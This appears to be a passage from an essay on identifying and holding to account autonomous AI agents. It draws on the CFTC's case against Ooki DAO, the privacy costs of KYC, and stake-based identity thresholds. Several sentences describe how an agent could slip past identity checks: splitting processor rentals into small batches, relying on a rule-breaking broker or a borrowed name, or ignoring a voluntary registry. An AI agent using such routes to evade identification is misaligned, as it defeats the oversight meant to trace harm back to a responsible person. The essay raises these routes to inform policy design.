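A regulator does not always need a name to go to court. The platform bZx let people trade with borrowed money and did no KYC checks. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to token holders, who later called themselves Ooki DAO. Kistner had told the community that the change would leave the founders unable to do anything if regulators contacted them.

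The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022. Because the DAO had no office or officers, the agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and announced this in the DAO's online forum. Several crypto organisations objected that a DAO was a technology, not a body anyone could sue. Judge William Orrick, however, held that the token holders had formed an unincorporated association under California law. He found the delivery sufficient after the CFTC had also served Bean and Kistner, whom it knew to be token holders.

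Nobody appeared in court to defend the Ooki DAO. In June 2023 Judge Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and banned it from trading. The founders and their company had already settled for $250,000. The order could not remove the smart contracts from the blockchain, and a fine against an association with no officers is hard to collect.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, Judge Orrick could treat the DAO as an association because people had joined it and used their votes to run a business. A single agent with no living operator has no members, so the same reasoning would not make the agent itself a defendant. A court could still deal with the operator's heirs, who have legal title to the money, or order a host to close the agent's account.

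### The cost to privacy

Identity checks create records that criminals can steal. In 2025 criminals bribed customer-support staff to copy the details of almost 70,000 Coinbase customers, including images of identity documents. A leak is worse when payments are public, because a thief who connects a name to a wallet address can see every payment to or from that address. An agent's payments may reveal even more, since they record what its operator reads, asks about and buys. Identity rules also exclude people who have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank estimates at around 800 million.

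Supporters of personhood credentials reply that a service can check the facts it needs without learning a user's name. Issuing the credential may still require sensitive data. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection agency ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human, to stop collecting data in the country. Also, if nobody can trace a credential to its holder, a victim can't use it to find the person responsible.

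One compromise is to keep the name sealed until a court orders its release. But whoever holds the sealed names becomes a target for thieves, and a government could demand them for its own reasons.

Requiring identification only when the stakes are high seems easier to defend. An agent that pays one cent for a weather forecast can do little harm with it, and most x402 payments are similarly small. A host could let such agents remain anonymous and still ask who is renting a hundred powerful processors. The host would have to add up related purchases, because an agent could avoid the check by renting the processors in small batches.

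### The four tests

The share of activity that passes through an identity check varies widely. On a regulated stock exchange, nearly all of it does, because brokers and exchanges must keep identity records. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks cover the customers of licensed exchanges and custodians. A voluntary register mostly attracts operators who want to look trustworthy, and they are the least likely to cause trouble.

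Identity checks alone are a poor way to recognise a harmful agent. Knight Capital was a well-known, regulated firm when its order router ran out of control. An identifier becomes useful once someone notices a problem, because it links the suspicious order or payment to others from the same source.

India's exchanges can act quickly because each order carries an identifier that the kill switch works on directly. Acting on a name in a KYC file takes much longer. The CFTC needed nearly nine months to get a judgment against Ooki DAO, even though the DAO did not defend itself.

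To trade on a stock exchange without being identified, an agent would need a broker willing to break the rules and risk its licence. On a crypto exchange, it would need a person willing to lend their name. An agent that already has its own wallet can ignore ERC-8004 without consequence, unless the host it wants to rent from requires an entry with a responsible person behind it.
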